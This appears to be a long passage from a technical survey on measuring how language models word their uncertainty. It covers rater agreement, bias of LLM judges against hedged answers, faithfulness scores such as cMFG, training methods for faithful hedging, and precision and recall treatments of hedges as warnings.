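Kappa for these labels was 0.498 on the first attempt. The raters then reread the definitions and redid the labels once, as their plan allowed, and kappa rose to 1.0 on 359 replies. This could mean that the definitions were clear once the raters followed them closely, but it doesn't show how well two people would agree on replies they hadn't already labelled.

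Agreement between raters also doesn't show that the labels match what readers notice. "It was likely 1869" and "It was 1869" both get the label "qualified", though many readers would hear a difference. Published results depend on where the raters drew this line, including the finding that 64% of hedged answers were wrong. Counting "likely" as hedged could change that figure considerably, and raters would agree just as well under the new rule.

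The correctness labels had a more serious problem. Raters agreed on 92.5% of them (kappa 0.853), but they had marked many replies that only ask for clarification as incorrect, including "I'm not sure which team you're referring to—could you provide more context?" The rubric counts such replies as abstentions. In the sample that both raters had rated, both had marked all 19 of these replies as incorrect.

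The researchers found the problem by checking the labels against the rubric before their analysis. They used an AI assistant to help review all 468 factual replies that contained language typical of a clarification request or refusal, and relabeled 247 of them as abstentions, including 238 replies to the incomplete questions. The published counts imply that every abstention in the final data came from this audit, except for four replies that had been cut off, so the raters had apparently never used the category.

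The audit changed the study's conclusions. In 238 replies to the incomplete questions (33.7%), the models asked for clarification or declined to answer. Of the answers they gave, 52% were wrong. If all 238 replies had stayed in the data as errors, the error rate would have been 68%, and it would have looked as if the models almost never asked for clarification. Many of the requests also contain "I'm not sure", so counting them as wrong answers could have made hedges seem to predict errors better than they did.

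Sadi and colleagues conclude that high agreement "establishes reliability, not validity". Both raters had applied the same rule consistently, but it wasn't the rule in the rubric. A third rater who had learned the task from them would probably have agreed with them. The audit examined only replies with certain kinds of language, so it would have missed mistakes in other replies. The researchers published every changed label beside the original so that others can check their decisions.

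### Model judges and hedged answers

Language models rate consistently, but some mark answers down for hedging even when the hedge has nothing to do with the question. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o added a hedge or an expression of certainty to each answer, and people checked the edits. Five LLM judges then decided whether each version matched a reference answer. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers that GPT-4 wrote, first without a hedge and then with one.

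| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 82.1% → 88.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 91.7% → 88.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 67.9% → 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 85.3% → 89.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 46.8% → 87.2% |

Four of the five judges rejected more answers, both right and wrong, when they contained a hedge. Their gains on wrong answers therefore show a greater readiness to reject rather than better judgment. The fifth judge, GPT-4-turbo, rejected slightly fewer hedged answers. Human raters were about equally accurate on plain answers (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%). The human test used only 100 answers, enough to rule out a drop as large as GPT-4o's but not a small one.

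Some of the added hedges were ambiguous. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then named an actor. A judge might reasonably have treated this answer as a refusal, especially if its instructions didn't cover such cases.

The same bias can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding hedges to the stronger model's answers cut its win rate to 22.8%. Some of this drop may not be an error, because a reader could sensibly prefer the answer without needless doubt when both are right. But a developer who used this judge to train a model would teach it to stop hedging, even where hedges were warranted.

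Newer judges do better when a question has a clear answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, took pairs of replies that people had compared, rewrote the better reply to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more assertive, and measured what share of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. It was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10.3% for o4-mini, 35.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 68.4% for Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge.

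Some of those changes are probably random. Across the 12 kinds of bias in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong, but also 291 from wrong to right. The pairs may also have been too easy, because the researchers kept a rewritten pair only if another strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still picked the better reply.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models on 500 pairs of answers in which the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was assertive. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Adding a prompt warning about bias toward assertive wording raised the two lower scores to about 96%, which suggests that the hedges caused some of the original errors. The study didn't include the same pairs in neutral wording, so some of the remaining errors may reflect a lack of knowledge.

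The bias appears to persist when there is no answer key. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 conference papers in a more confident and a less confident style without changing the content. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed them and consistently favoured confident writing.

The less confident versions were quite extreme, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. They also scored lowest on an automatic check of whether the rewriting preserved the facts. Human reviewers might have marked them down too, and the study doesn't compare the models with people. Even so, the result matters for rating how well a reply communicates uncertainty, because that task rarely has an answer key either.

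Whether judges favour or penalise hedges seems to depend on the judge and the task, so an evaluator can't assume a penalty and add a few points to compensate. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which GPT-4V had rated replies to questions about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The preferred replies may also have been more accurate, but the paper reports that judges can favour hedged replies even when the visual content is the same.

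Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1, as a judge, agrees with HealthBench's physicians about as often as the physicians agree with one another, with both rates between 55% and 75%. But a judge could agree that often and still react to hedges in a way that no physician does, so comparing overall agreement rates may not reveal this bias.

### A rating protocol

An evaluator should first define the labels and include borderline examples, since a definition that works for "definitely" and "I don't know" may fail on the replies in between. The table gives one possible set of labels for replies to "When did the canal open?"

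| Reply | Type of reply | How sure it sounds |
|---|---|---|
| "It was probably 1869." | Answer | Weak hedge, separate from a plain statement |
| "I can't be definitive, but 1869." | Answer | Strong hedge |
| "Digging began in 1859 and the canal opened in 1869." | Answer | No hedge |
| "If you mean the Suez Canal, 1869." | Answer with a stated assumption | No hedge about the date |
| "I'm not sure which canal you mean." | Clarification request | No rating, because there is no answer |

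Raters need a separate column and instructions for judging whether the doubt suits the evidence. They can label the type of reply and how sure it sounds without the answer key, and hiding the key at this stage is better because someone who knows an answer is wrong may read more doubt into it. To judge whether the doubt is appropriate, they need to see the evidence, such as the sources available to the model or the results of asking it the question repeatedly.

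Two people should then rate the same sample independently, without knowing which model wrote each reply. If they agree poorly, the evaluator can clarify the definitions, but should then measure agreement again on new replies. The results should include raw agreement, kappa and the frequency of each label. Some disagreements will remain however clear the definitions are, because people read "I guess" differently. When raters score how sure a reply sounds, the evaluator should keep their different scores instead of making them settle on one number.

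Someone who didn't do the rating should then audit the labels. They should check whether the raters used every category, then compare a random sample of labels, including ones both raters agreed on, with the written definitions. If 100 randomly chosen labels contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. A rare but important category, such as clarification requests, therefore needs a larger sample of its own.

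If a model will do the remaining ratings, the evaluator should test it on pairs of answers that differ only in their hedges. Suppose the model judge accepts 184 of 200 correct answers. After the evaluator adds hedges, the judge rejects 18 answers it had accepted and accepts 4 it had rejected, so its acceptance rate falls from 92% to 85%. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Running the judge twice on the unchanged answers would show how many verdicts change even without added hedges.

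The right result of this test depends on what the judge is rating. A hedge should not change whether the judge considers an answer correct, but it should lower the rating for how sure the answer sounds. If the judge is rating how well the reply communicates uncertainty, a hedge should raise the rating when the evidence is weak and lower it when the evidence is strong. The test therefore needs both weak-evidence and strong-evidence pairs, because a judge that always rewards hedges would fail only on the strong-evidence pairs.

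## Comparing the wording with the model's own confidence

Faithfulness measures compare how confident an answer sounds with the model's internal confidence in it. The rationale is that a model can express its own uncertainty even if it can't identify which of its answers are false.

The standard doesn't need an answer key, so an evaluator can apply it to questions whose answers nobody has checked. Unlike calibration, it also scores each answer individually.

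### Scoring one answer

Later studies have largely adopted the measure that Yona and colleagues proposed in 2024. It has four steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Rate how decisive each claim sounds, from 0 to 1. This is the probability that someone would give the claim if they judged only by the reply. A language model does the rating.
3. Ask the question 20 more times. The share of new answers that don't contradict the claim is the model's internal confidence in it.
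4. Subtract the average gap between decisiveness and confidence from 1.

As a formula, for an answer with n claims:

Faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model replies, "The Suez Canal is in Egypt, and I think it opened in 1859." The judge rates the location 1.0 for decisiveness and the date 0.7. None of the 20 new answers contradicts the location, but 10 contradict the date, so the confidences are 1.0 and 0.5. The gaps are 0 and 0.2, and the answer scores 0.9. Without "I think", the gap for the date would be 0.5 and the answer would score 0.75. Needless hedging lowers the score as much as missing hedges do, because only the size of the gap counts.

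Averaging over claims can hide a serious mismatch in a long answer. If the model stated the date flatly but added eight more facts that it never contradicts, its score would rise from 0.75 to 0.95, even though the date would be just as misleading. This hardly affected Yona and colleagues' tests, which used short factual questions that can usually be answered with one claim.

### Why the average needs confidence bands

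Average faithfulness over many answers depends heavily on how often the model is internally confident. Suppose a model always sounds certain and makes 100 claims, 90 with an internal confidence of 0.95 and 10 with 0.25. Each claim's faithfulness equals its internal confidence, so the plain average is 0.88, which is a high score for a model that never expresses doubt.

*Conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG, sorts the answers into ten bands of internal confidence, averages faithfulness within each band, and then averages the bands with equal weight. In this example only two bands contain claims, and the score falls to (0.95 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.60. If all ten bands contained claims, a model that always sounded certain would score 0.5, which Yona and colleagues use as the baseline.

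The paper says that a model with a random level of decisiveness would also score 0.5, but this is true only if the model switches between complete certainty and complete doubt. The table shows what some simple policies would score if every band contained answers with one claim each.

| How the model words its answers | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always certain | 0.50 |
| Completely certain or completely doubtful, at random | 0.50 |
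| Anywhere from 0% to 100% sure, at random | 0.67 |
| Always 50% sure | 0.75 |
| Always matches its confidence | 1.00 |

A model that began every answer with "It's possible that" would therefore score about 0.75, although it would hedge the same way whether its confidence was high or low. An evaluator who reports a cMFG near or below 0.75 should also report whether decisiveness rises with confidence, for example by giving the correlation between the two.

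Empty confidence bands are another problem. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* uses a revised score, cMFG*, which averages only over the range of confidence that a model shows. This makes the estimate more stable but changes the baseline. A model whose confidence runs from 0.6 to 1 would score about 0.80 by always sounding certain and about 0.90 by always sounding 80% sure.

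Neither version scores abstentions, since a reply that makes no claim has no decisiveness to rate. If the model in the example declined the 10 questions it was unsure of, its plain average would rise from 0.88 to 0.95. Declining may be good behaviour, but the average rises because the model answers fewer questions, so the score should be reported with the share of questions the model answered. In Yona and colleagues' tests, models declined 1% of questions under a plain prompt and 10% when asked to express uncertainty.

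### What prompting achieves

With plain prompts, the five models that Yona and colleagues tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57, as expected from models that never hedge. Most improved only slightly when told to hedge if uncertain. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure people and works. Even there, decisiveness was only weakly related to confidence, because the model hedged some high-confidence answers and stated some low-confidence ones without hedging.

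*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. Average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when the prompt didn't ask the model to express uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of four simple requests for each model and dataset. The paper also tested system prompts that describe the model as highly aware of its own confidence and give examples of hedges. On PopQA, these prompts raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73.

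Much of the gain came from the hedge examples, since prompts without the description of self-awareness still raised GPT-4o-mini's score to about 0.69, roughly two-thirds of the full gain. The final scores are also close to what a model could get by always sounding 50% sure, so they don't establish that the model hedged the answers it was less sure of. Human raters preferred the new replies 83% of the time over replies from a prompt that simply asked for hedging, but people can prefer a reply without knowing how consistently the model would repeat it.

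Liu and colleagues also report that techniques for matching confidence to accuracy can make wording less faithful. Two of the three techniques they tried cut cMFG to between 0.10 and 0.29. These scores are suspiciously low, because even the worst possible wording would score about 0.25 with one claim per answer and every band filled. The handling of empty bands may explain part of the drop. The third technique, which adjusts the model's temperature, raised cMFG in 8 of 16 cases and lowered it in 5.

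The choice of judge also matters. Liu and colleagues compared decisiveness ratings with human readings of the same hedges and found a correlation of 0.67 for their own judge and prompt, but only 0.21 for the 2024 set-up. Small differences between the early scores therefore probably mean little.

### Letting the model define its own hedges

All these scores assume that the model uses hedges as people do, but it might use them consistently with different meanings. If a model said "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 0.9, readers would misjudge its confidence. An evaluator who knew what confidence each hedge stood for could still interpret them correctly, much as one could for the GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues taught to express confidence with men's names.

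In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan looked for such codes in 13 models, using 11 datasets. They define a hedge's *marker internal confidence* as the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where that hedge appears. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences and its confidence in them is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the value for "I think" is 0.7. They also calculate a value for the sentences without a hedge, treating the lack of a hedge as a marker.

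The confidence each hedge stood for was fairly stable within a dataset but not between datasets. Values estimated for GPT-5's hedges on one part of a dataset differed from the model's confidence on the rest by 0.11 on average, and from its confidence on a different dataset by 0.26. An evaluator who worked out how confident GPT-5 is when it writes "likely" in answers to science questions couldn't safely apply that figure to another subject.

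The order of the hedges looked more dependable. When Liu and Cohan ranked each model's markers by internal confidence and compared the rankings between datasets, the average correlation was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But much of this correlation came from the unhedged sentences. Without them, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B, going from 0.77 to 0.78.

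For example, suppose a model's markers, from most to least confident, are a plain statement, "likely", "I think" and "possibly" on one dataset, and a plain statement, "possibly", "likely" and "I think" on another. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.4. Without the plain statement, which comes first in both, it drops to −0.5. The model is consistently more confident when it doesn't hedge, but a reader learns little about its confidence from which hedge it uses.

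With prompts like those in *MetaFaith*, the hedges' confidence values moved even closer together on all four models that Liu and Cohan tried. For Llama 3.1 8B, their spread relative to the average fell from 0.29 to 0.13. The prompts may raise cMFG partly by making models hedge more, without making them better at choosing which hedge to use.

### Reasoning models and the choice of estimator

Long chains of reasoning make internal confidence harder to define. If an evaluator simply reruns the question, the new chain may take different steps in a different order, with nothing to compare the original steps against. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* therefore scores each step separately and estimates the model's confidence in it in three ways:

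- **Hidden states.** The estimate weights the step's token probabilities using the model's internal activations, and carries over some of the confidence from earlier steps.
- **Token probabilities.** The estimate is high when the model strongly favours one next token over the alternatives.
- **Resampled steps.** The model gets the question and all the earlier steps, then writes ten new continuations. A judge counts how many are consistent with the original step.

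The table shows cMFG* for two reasoning models, averaged over five datasets. The last column is the correlation between a step's decisiveness and its estimated confidence, averaged over models, tasks and prompts.

| Estimate of confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B | Correlation with decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.771 | 0.734 | 0.21 |
| Token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.759 | 0.45 |
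| Resampled steps | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.16 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B is more faithful than QwQ-32B by two of the estimates and less faithful by the third, even though the reasoning texts are the same for all three.

Some of this disagreement may come from the scales. The token-probability figure has no natural upper limit, so the researchers divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. A raw value of 6 becomes 0.75, which matches a step that sounds 75% sure. If they had divided by 10, it would have become 0.60 and the same step would have scored 0.85. The choice of divisor has little effect on a correlation as long as few values reach the cap, but the correlation also varies widely between the estimates, so scaling can't be the whole explanation. Resampling has a different weakness, because a model may continue a calculation in another way when there are several good methods, and a judge could mistake that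 for doubt.

The same study isolated the effect of reasoning training by comparing ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level science questions, this training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's decisiveness from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence, estimated from hidden states, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Its cMFG* fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The trained version wrote more hesitations and self-corrections even though its confidence hadn't fallen, so someone who read its reasoning would probably think it less sure than it was.

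Prompts that helped ordinary models also had almost no effect on the faithfulness of reasoning models, whichever estimate the researchers used.

### Training and rewriting for a higher score

Training can close the gap between a model's wording and its confidence by changing either one. A model that always sounds certain would become perfectly faithful if training made it give the same answer every time it was asked the same question, even if that answer was wrong. An evaluator therefore needs to check whether training changed the model's answers as well as its hedges.

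*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. The method samples ten answers to each training question, measures confidence by how far they agree, and adds a hedge from a fixed table to each answer, such as "likely" for a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70. The model then trains on its own hedged answers. On PopQA, cMFG rose from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo2 13B and from 0.52 to 0.71 for Tülu 3 8B. OLMo2's accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points on any of three datasets, and the mix of answers it gave on PopQA barely changed.

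To prepare the training data, DeBERTa, a small language model, checked the sampled answers for contradictions, and Mistral 12B worked the hedges into the sentences. GPT-5 graded the results in the final test, but its instructions used the same table of hedges, so the score mainly shows that the trained model learned the table. The table draws on research into how people read such phrases, but some of the results are still strange. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us". The phrase correctly signals low confidence in that name, but a reader would think the model was ruling him out. About a third of OLMo2's replies used "impossible".

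Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train models to put a confidence number after each sentence. The reward is higher when the number is close to the agreement among the model's sampled answers, and it has smaller components for accuracy, calibration and format. The model also predicts how faithful its numbers are, and replies with above-average faithfulness get extra weight if that prediction is accurate. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then turns the numbers into hedges. The table shows average cMFG* on ten datasets.

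| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Metacognitive feedback, as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Metacognitive feedback, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 on the same test, even with a MetaFaith prompt. The small trained models scored much higher. If their confidence covers most of the range from 0 to 1, they could not have scored that high by always hedging moderately.

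The size of the improvement is less certain. Llama's starting scores on all ten datasets are identical to those in the 2025 *MetaFaith* study, which used the older cMFG, so the rise from 0.60 may compare two different metrics. The reinforcement learning used only PopQA, but the other nine tasks weren't new to the models, which had already trained on examples from all ten, with confidence labels, to learn the output format.

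It is also unclear how much the self-predictions contribute. The extra weight comes from multiplying by 2 − (predicted − actual faithfulness)². A perfect prediction doubles the weight, but a poor one, such as 0.9 when the actual value is 0.5, still multiplies it by 1.84. Faithful replies therefore count for nearly twice as much as in ordinary reinforcement learning even when the self-prediction is poor, and the comparison in the table can't separate the effect of this extra weight from that of accurate self-prediction.

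Qwen3-32B judged accuracy during training and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged it in the test, so on that part of the reward the model wasn't simply learning to satisfy the judge used in the test. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also wrote the hedges. Training and testing both defined confidence as agreement among samples, so a different estimate of confidence might change the result, as it did for reasoning models.

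*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* also reports large gains in "faithfulness", but it uses the word for how well an answer's truth matches how sure the answer would sound to readers. In the terms used here, that is a form of calibration.

The method estimates the chance that an answer is right, adjusts the estimate using questions with known answers, looks up hedges that convey the adjusted probability, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. Its score represents readers' interpretations as a Beta distribution, a curve over probabilities from 0 to 1 with parameters α and β, and measures how far the truth would shift it:

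Divergence = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution)

KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The sum α + β is larger when readers agree more closely. Suppose readers take "It was very probably 1859" to mean 90% confidence and agree fairly well, with α = 9 and β = 1. The divergence would be about 0.05 if the answer were right, but because it is wrong, the divergence is about 3.7. On Yona and colleagues' measure, the same reply would be perfectly faithful if the model gave 1859 in nine of ten samples.

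The rewriting reduced divergence by up to 66% and calibration error by up to 58% on questions from the same dataset as those used for the adjustment. The three small models that rated how confident each hedge sounds, and so determined which hedges the method would choose, also graded the rewritten answers. The researchers checked these models' ratings against human ratings, which helps, but any quirk in how the models rate a hedge would still improve the score without helping a human reader.

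### Faithfully confident and wrong

A model that answers 1859 every time and states it without hedging has a faithfulness score of 1, even if the answer is wrong. Like Yona and colleagues, Eikema and colleagues treat such errors as failures of knowledge, not communication. Their training only makes a model express the uncertainty it already has. They leave factual accuracy to the underlying model or to improvements such as letting it look things up.

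This distinction helps a developer choose a fix. If a model's wording is certain but its confidence in a wrong answer is low, training it to hedge could help. If it has firmly learned the wrong year, the developer needs to give it better information.

But the results of Tan and colleagues suggest that agreement among samples doesn't capture everything the model could report, contrary to what this view assumes. Asking a model whether its answer was true gave some indication of errors even when all its samples agreed. Suppose a model used this signal and wrote "I think it was 1859", which sounds 70% sure. The hedge would be a useful warning of doubt the model really has, but the measure would lower its faithfulness from 1 to 0.7 because its samples all agree.

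Faithfulness also doesn't show whether the model's confidence is reliable. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues compared cMFG with the Brier score of the models' internal confidence and found a positive correlation for all 16 models, though it was weak for several. Since a higher Brier score is worse, wording tended to be more faithful where confidence predicted correctness less well.

The objection therefore still holds for readers. Suppose a perfectly faithful model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. When asked repeatedly, it gives varying answers to 8 of them and the same wrong answer to the other 12, so it hedges the 8 and states the 12 flatly. If a larger model varies on only 2 of the questions it gets wrong but still repeats the same wrong answer on 12, the share of its errors that it states flatly rises from 60% to 86%, while its faithfulness score stays at 1. A developer who publishes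 a faithfulness score could show this by also publishing the error rate among the answers the model is most confident in.

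## How uncertainty scores relate to precision and recall

An evaluator can measure how many errors a reader could catch by paying attention to a model's hedges, which a faithfulness score doesn't show. To do this, the evaluator treats every hedge as a warning and calculates warning precision (the share of hedged answers that are wrong) and warning recall (the share of wrong answers that are hedged).

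### Hedges as warnings

A reader who checks only the hedged answers is using the hedges as a classifier, which can be scored for precision and recall. Sadi and colleagues say that precision and F1 do not apply to their study of five open models because they did not train or test a classifier, but their published percentages are enough to calculate these scores. The coverage and error rates imply about 518 wrong answers and 651 right ones. The models hedged 24.7% of the wrong answers and 11.1% of the right ones. The counts below are calculated from these figures and do not appear in the paper.

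| | Hedged | Not hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 128 | 390 | 518 |
| Right | 72 | 579 | 651 |
| Total | 200 | 969 | 1,169 |

Warning precision is 128/200, or 64.0%, and warning recall is 128/518, or 24.7%. Their harmonic mean, F1, is about 0.36.

If the models had hedged every answer, precision would have fallen to 44.3%, the overall error rate, but recall would have risen to 100% and F1 to about 0.61. That is much higher than the real F1 of 0.36, even though the hedges would no longer help readers find the errors. Hedging a random 30% of the answers would be enough to match the real F1. Useless hedging can score this well because F1 leaves out the 579 right answers that the models stated plainly, which readers would lose if every answer were hedged.

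The *false-alarm rate*, the share of right answers that the model hedged, brings them back in. Here it is 72/651, or 11.1%. Recall exceeds it by 13.6 percentage points. For a model that hedges at random, the expected gap is zero however often it hedges, and for one that hedges everything it is exactly zero (100% minus 100%). The gap is also closely related to AUROC. When answers are only hedged or not hedged,

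AUROC = (1 + warning recall − false-alarm rate) / 2

This gives 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 using their three labels for wording (hedged, qualified and assertive), so separating assertive answers from the rest did not help find errors.

Warning precision also depends on how many answers are wrong. This table compares the study's complete questions with those that lacked context. The precision column is again calculated from the published rates.

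| Version of the question | Error rate | Warning precision | Warning recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 39.1% | 64% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Missing context | 52.0% | 64% | 27.3% | 16.4% |

The false-alarm rate doubled when context was missing, but warning precision stayed the same because more of the answers were wrong. On easier questions, with only 10% of answers wrong, the same overall recall and false-alarm rate would have given a warning precision of 20% instead of 64%. An evaluator therefore shouldn't compare warning precision between models or benchmarks with different error rates.

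Recall is also hard to interpret on its own. Gemma 4 31B hedged 39.2% of its wrong answers and Nemotron 3 Super only 17.5%. Gemma may have been better at recognising its errors, or it may just have hedged more often. Each model's false-alarm rate would help to distinguish these explanations. Publishing all four counts for each model is safest, since readers can calculate the other measures from them.

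A second set of results shows that precision can be misleading. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) studies questions where a model's own knowledge may conflict with a document it was given. It takes the claims that two models made from their own knowledge and groups them by wording.

| Wording | Qwen: claims, share right | Llama: claims, share right |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626, 79.9% | 1,025, 70.9% |
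| No hedge word | 1,758, 58.7% | 712, 61.1% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120, 41.7% | 484, 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99, 28.3% | 237, 30.0% |

If the last two rows count as warnings, warning precision is 64% for Qwen and 56% for Llama. Qwen hedges on 14% of its errors (recall) and 5% of its correct answers (false-alarm rate), while Llama hedges on 41% and 22%. The gap between recall and false-alarm rate is 9 points for Qwen and 20 for Llama, so Llama's hedges better separate wrong answers from right ones, despite their lower precision.

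For both models, accuracy falls steadily across the rows from the most confident wording to the least, with plain statements second. A reader who took a plain statement from Qwen to be as reliable as "I am confident" would be wrong about twice as often as they expected. Grouping the wording into only hedged and not hedged hides this difference.

### Precision and recall in long answers

For a long answer, precision usually means the share of its claims that are true, and recall means the share of needed facts it includes. Both measure the answer's content rather than its hedges, but they also depend on how the model handles uncertain claims.

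Precision alone is easy to maximise. As *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out, a model that states a single safe fact scores 1.0. Recall is harder to measure, because someone has to decide which facts the answer needed. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that nobody can usually list every claim an ideal long answer would contain, and describes a workaround called recall@K:

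Recall@K = min(true claims / K, 1)

The evaluator chooses K, the number of true claims a user would want. An answer with 8 true claims has a recall of 67% if K is 12 and 100% if K is 8, regardless of which facts it includes. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead builds a list of reference facts from documents retrieved for the question. This checks which facts the answer includes, but the result depends on what the search finds. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* avoids this problem by using explanations of motor-racing strategy, for which the race data provide a complete list of reference facts.

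Suppose a short history of the Suez Canal needs 12 facts. A model drafts 10 claims. It has high confidence in six, all of them true, and low confidence in the other four, two of which are true. All eight true claims are among the 12 needed facts. The table shows precision and then recall for three ways of handling the low-confidence claims, under three grading rules.

| The model's treatment of the doubtful claims | Hedged claims count as stated | Hedged claims don't count | Hedged claims count for recall only |
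|---|---|---|---|
| States them plainly | 80%, 67% | 80%, 67% | 80%, 67% |
| Leaves them out | 100%, 50% | 100%, 50% | 100%, 50% |
| Hedges them | 80%, 67% | 100%, 50% | 100%, 67% |

Leaving out the doubtful claims raises precision and lowers recall. Hedging them changes neither score under the first column's rule and has the same effect as deleting them under the second column's rule. Neither rule seems right, because the hedged answer gives the reader two more true facts than the short answer, and a warning that the plain answer lacks.

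The rule in the last column gives the hedged answer the best score, but a model could exploit it by hedging all ten claims. The model would keep its recall of 67% and have no plain claims that could lower its precision. An evaluator can avoid choosing a rule by reporting plain and hedged claims separately. In this example, all six plain claims and two of the four hedged ones are true. The plain claims cover 50% of the needed facts, and the hedged ones cover another 17%. A model that hedged everything would then have no plain coverage.

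### Known and unknown facts

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for hedging in long answers. Each of its roughly 4,000 questions lists the facts to cover, such as a film's director, release date and running time, so that all models address the same points. The questions cover people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, and the answers come from the Wikidata database.

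The procedure begins by asking the model about each fact separately, five times at a temperature of 1. The fact counts as unknown if all five answers are wrong, and as known otherwise. The model then writes the long answer, with an instruction to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of, and GPT-4o labels each fact in the answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Three of the measures are:

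- **Known to correct rate:** the share of known facts that the model states correctly.
- **Unknown to uncertain rate:** the share of unknown facts that the model marks as uncertain.
- **Uncertain accuracy:** the share of uncertain facts that were in fact unknown.

The unknown-to-uncertain rate resembles warning recall, and uncertain accuracy resembles warning precision. However, the warning here concerns a gap in the model's knowledge rather than an error in a particular answer.

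The ten models stated most known facts correctly in their long answers (79% to 96%) but rarely marked unknown ones as uncertain. GPT-4 did so most often, for 6.0% of them. Uncertain accuracy ranged from 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 58% for Qwen2-7B, but the last two columns of this table, estimated from the published scores, suggest that Qwen2-7B is not far better at hedging.

| Model | Uncertain accuracy | Unknown facts marked uncertain | Facts unknown to the model | Known facts marked uncertain |
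|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.8% | 6.0% | 15% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.3% | 1.0% | 25% | 4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 40.0% | 0.8% | 23% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 57.8% | 4.0% | 51% | 3% |

Qwen2-7B lacked about half the facts, so random hedging would have given it an uncertain accuracy of about 51%. GPT-4 would have got 15%, slightly more than its actual score. Neither model's hedges were much better than chance, and Claude's were worse. Most of the difference in uncertain accuracy between GPT-4 and Qwen2-7B comes from how many of the facts each model lacked.

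The definition of "known" probably makes the models look worse than they were. A model that gets a date right in one of five attempts has good reason to hedge, but UNCLE counts the date as known and treats the hedge as a mistake. Yang and colleagues suggest that a stricter threshold could separate out facts that a model only might know. The definition is less likely to explain the low rate for unknown facts, because the models had failed all five attempts at those.

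Training made models hedge much more but correctly state fewer of the facts they knew. After training on long answers, Llama-3-8B marked 40.7% of unknown facts as uncertain, up from 1.1%, but the share of known facts it stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. *Expression accuracy*, the share of all facts that the model either knew and stated correctly or didn't know and marked as uncertain, barely changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%. Training on a mixture of long and short examples raised it to 53.6%.

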